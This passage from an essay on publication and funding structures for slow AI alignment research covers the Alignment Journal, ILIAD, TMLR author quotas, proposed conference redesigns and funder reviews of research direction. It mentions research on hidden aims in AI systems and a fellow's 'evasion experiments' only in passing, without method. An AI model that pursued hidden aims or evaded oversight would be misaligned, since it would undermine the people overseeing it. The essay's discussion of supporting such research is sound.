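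The journal is itself under time pressure, because its main funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has paid for only the first year. Publishing there is also a career risk, since authors can't publish the same work at a conference and a hiring committee may not have heard of the journal. To give authors some reason to finish, the organisers are considering awards with regular deadlines. An author who missed one would lose the chance of a prize but could still publish, which seems a good compromise if people need due dates.

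An acceptance from this journal would give a funder useful evidence that slow work had produced results. But a researcher in the third year of a five-year project may have nothing to submit, and the journal doesn't pay salaries.

### ILIAD and its proceedings

The journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics and theory of alignment. About 120 people attended the first in Berkeley in 2024, and the second, called ODYSSEY, took place there in August 2025. In an update on its proceedings, ILIAD (2025) complained that alignment work at machine learning conferences and companies is heavily slanted towards near-term concerns and empirically testable ideas. The organisers thought this was partly justified, since better models allow better tests, but they also thought abstract and long-term work lacked a good venue.

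Authors could submit to ODYSSEY in any format, and could publish the same paper elsewhere before or afterwards. This suits slow work because a student can get comments on a half-finished theory without giving up a later conference paper. ILIAD also called the submission date a soft deadline.

The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers had little experience of reviewing and randomly assigned each author two papers to review, often outside their expertise. They called the delay silly, "doubly so in a short-timeline world", and set a target of two months or less. For ODYSSEY they offered reviewers $200, or $400 for an excellent review, which came to about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers responded more slowly after the conference, which may mean that the deadline had motivated them more than the money.

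A gathering of 120 theorists can also judge whether someone's project is making progress, because many of them will have tried similar ideas. But people who share assumptions may mistake a stalled project for a deep one. The organisers want to bring in reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, which is a sensible precaution.

### TMLR and its quotas

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has taken submissions on a rolling basis since 2022, apart from a pause over the winter holidays. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* base acceptance on whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether at least some readers would be interested, so a paper with a modest contribution can pass. TMLR says it puts correctness ahead of significance so that it can publish work on topics that mainstream venues may not yet accept. This policy should help an unusual paper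 on hidden aims in AI systems, but it also makes TMLR a good place to publish small slices of a larger project.

Decisions can be slow even with rolling submission. Robertson (2026) examined 4,865 papers that TMLR had decided on (*How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*) and found that the median decision came 45 days after the third review, although TMLR aims for 35. TMLR rejected about 28% of the papers, and the rate hardly depended on how long authors had waited. Authors can't plan a job application around a TMLR decision as easily as around a conference decision.

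In 2026 TMLR began limiting how many papers each author can submit in a year. Authors start the year with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/*a*ᵖ)

TMLR allows two papers a year to someone who always writes alone and nine papers to someone who always writes in groups of nine, so *p* is about 0.54. These limits double for people who review or edit for TMLR.

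The rule comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*. Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, wanted to avoid punishing collaboration without rewarding people who add names to a paper to save on quota. He borrowed a model of credit in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*)

This model fits surveys of how researchers assign credit. The last column of the table shows its result for a lead author who uses the whole quota.

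| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers allowed per year | Lead author's total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 3.2 |

By this measure, someone who added eight names to every paper could earn about 60% more credit than someone who worked alone. Shah acknowledges that rules this generous to large groups can reward padded author lists. A rule that removed the reward would limit an author who works in groups of nine to five papers a year. TMLR instead relies on its authorship policy, which requires everyone listed to have made a substantial intellectual contribution.

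The quota makes no difference to a researcher who produces one paper on hidden aims every three years, except that reviewers may have fewer small papers to read. It could hurt a theorist who works alone, because rejected papers count and resubmissions count again, so a single paper that is rejected and resubmitted would use up the year's quota. A professor who has reached the limit at TMLR can send the next small paper to NeurIPS.

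TMLR's reviewing capacity also limits how far it can grow. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) reports about 150 submissions a month and 2,026 reviewers. By default, TMLR gives each reviewer at most six papers a year, and each paper needs three reviews, so those reviewers could handle about 4,050 papers a year, compared with the roughly 1,800 it was receiving. If TMLR also received a tenth of the 40,000 papers that Raffel estimates were submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, it would need over 40% more reviewers than it had in 2024.

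The shared reviewing system for natural language processing conferences, which takes papers in several rounds a year, has already had a similar problem. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions in May, compared with 10,518 in January. The number of qualified area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424, so the load on each went from about seven papers to twelve, and the organisers had to require more reviewing from authors. More frequent rounds evidently don't protect reviewers from a surge in submissions.

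### Redesigning conferences

ICLR is trying a smaller change for 2027, limiting each author to one paper on which no author is qualified to review. It did so because, by its own count, about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. Many physicists or mathematicians new to alignment would fall under this limit, but one paper a year should be enough for anyone doing slow work.

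In *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025), Chen, Duan and colleagues argue that caps of any kind miss the point. A cap moves the pressure to publish around without reducing it, and can hurt junior researchers who need a publication record. They propose a federated conference with three parts:

1. **Reviewing.** A consortium of academic societies reviews papers throughout the year and publishes those it accepts.
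2. **Meetings.** Authors present accepted papers at a regional hub of their choice, which a university, a laboratory or students might organise.
3. **Online links.** Hubs share keynote talks, permanent poster halls and discussion channels for particular subjects.

Without review deadlines tied to a yearly event, the fellow could finish the evasion experiments before submitting. Nobody has tried the whole design. NSF's experience of dropping deadlines gives some reason to expect fewer rushed papers, but those deadlines were for grant proposals.

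Chen and colleagues' objection to caps also applies to their own proposal. If hiring committees continue to count papers, students will submit as many as before, only on different days. Their paper also gives two different sizes for a hub, 50 to 200 people in one place and 500 to 1,500 in another. The 13,307 attendees of NeurIPS 2024 would need about 9 to 27 of the larger hubs, or 67 to 266 of the smaller ones.

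Regional hubs might also harm a small speciality. Perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could usefully discuss a new approach to hidden aims, and a federated conference would spread them over several continents. ILIAD instead brings people together by subject.

Raffel's three proposals, which he presents half in jest, respond to AI-written papers rather than to the neglect of slow research. The first is a print-only journal that accepts only handwritten submissions, to guarantee some human effort. The second is a journal in which AI systems review papers within minutes for a modest fee. The fellow could submit the comparison table there, which would leave human reviewers more time for the evasion experiments. The journal would probably handle Alice's argument badly, since acceptance would show little more than that a paper met the basic requirements.

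His third idea, a retrospective conference, comes closest to a selection process suited to slow work. It would take no submissions. Its committee would invite researchers whose work had proved influential over the past year or so, and they could talk about whatever they were doing now. Researchers would have no deadline, and the committee could see how a paper had been used before judging its importance. But looking back only a year would still favour fast work, because other researchers can adopt a new benchmark within months, while a theoretical result about hidden aims might take five years to find a use. Looking back five or ten years would be fairer to slow work, though it wouldn't help a researcher who needed a job in the meantime.

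None of these conference designs helps a funder see how a long project is progressing. They change when a researcher can present results, but the researcher still needs results to present.

### Reviewing the direction as well as the output

A funder could keep its grant review but use it to decide whether a proxy problem still serves the target problem. No funder appears to schedule a separate review of this question. The review could take place two years into a five-year grant. The researcher would bring a list, written at the start, of the difficulties the proxy left out, show which ones the project had added back, and explain what had changed.

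The funder would then decide separately whether the researcher must change direction and whether to keep paying them. If the proxy no longer served the target, the researcher would have to change direction but would keep the salary until the grant ended. Only someone who could not credibly account for the two years would lose the money. Researchers would have less reason to defend an approach they privately thought would not work. This would also follow Manso's advice to give early feedback while tolerating early failure.

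More frequent reviews would catch stalled projects sooner, but they would also make more mistakes. Suppose a funder starts 100 five-year projects. Half are patient and will succeed if they run for the full five years, and the other half have stalled. Each review stops half of the remaining stalled projects and wrongly stops 10% of the remaining patient ones. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each review as independent.)

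| Reviews | Patient projects that finish | Total years of funding | Years of funding per finished project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 | 10.0 |
| One, after year 2 | 45 | 410 | 9.1 |
| Every year | 33 | 302 | 9.2 |

With yearly reviews, the funder loses a quarter of the projects that would have finished with a single review, and the money saved buys no more successes elsewhere. One review is only slightly better than none. Real reviewers would tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra reviews would do less harm than the table shows but would also catch fewer stalled projects. The table also leaves out researchers who choose safer projects because they expect a review every year, which would be another reason against frequent reviews.

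The design depends on reviewers who can recognise a good research direction. Few people can do this for research on hidden aims, and they may be the researcher's friends or rivals. A funder could pay them properly, as the Alignment Journal plans to, since even $3,000 is small compared with a five-year grant. It could also ask anyone whose project it stopped to write up why the approach failed, and the journal might publish the write-up. Someone who had worked hard on a dead end should be able to explain the failure in detail that someone who had done little would struggle to invent, although AI tools may make a plausible explanation easier to fake.

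The table compares the designs on the clock they change, the evidence for them and the main way they could go wrong.

| Design | Clock changed | Evidence for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long funding for people | Grant | HHMI's scientists, who were already highly successful | Choosing people who are best at proxy problems |
| Organisation with its own agenda, such as ARC | Grants and conference cycles, for its staff | One case, with a public test of its methods | Hiding failure, or drifting to what it can measure |
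| Alignment Journal | Conference cycle | A trial of paid reviews and reviewer abstracts in 2025 | Losing its funding, or carrying little weight with employers |
| ILIAD | Conference cycle, through soft deadlines | Nine papers in its first issue, after eight months | Too few outside critics |
| TMLR with quotas | Conference cycle | Thousands of reviewed papers, but no data on choice of problem | Too few reviewers, and padded author lists |
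| Federated conference | Conference cycle | None, apart from NSF's experience with proposals | Scattering specialists |
| Retrospective conference | Conference cycle | None | Favouring work that quickly becomes popular |
| Reviews of direction | Grant, by changing what the gate decides | Manso's theory, but no trial in AI safety | Reviewers who cannot judge the direction |
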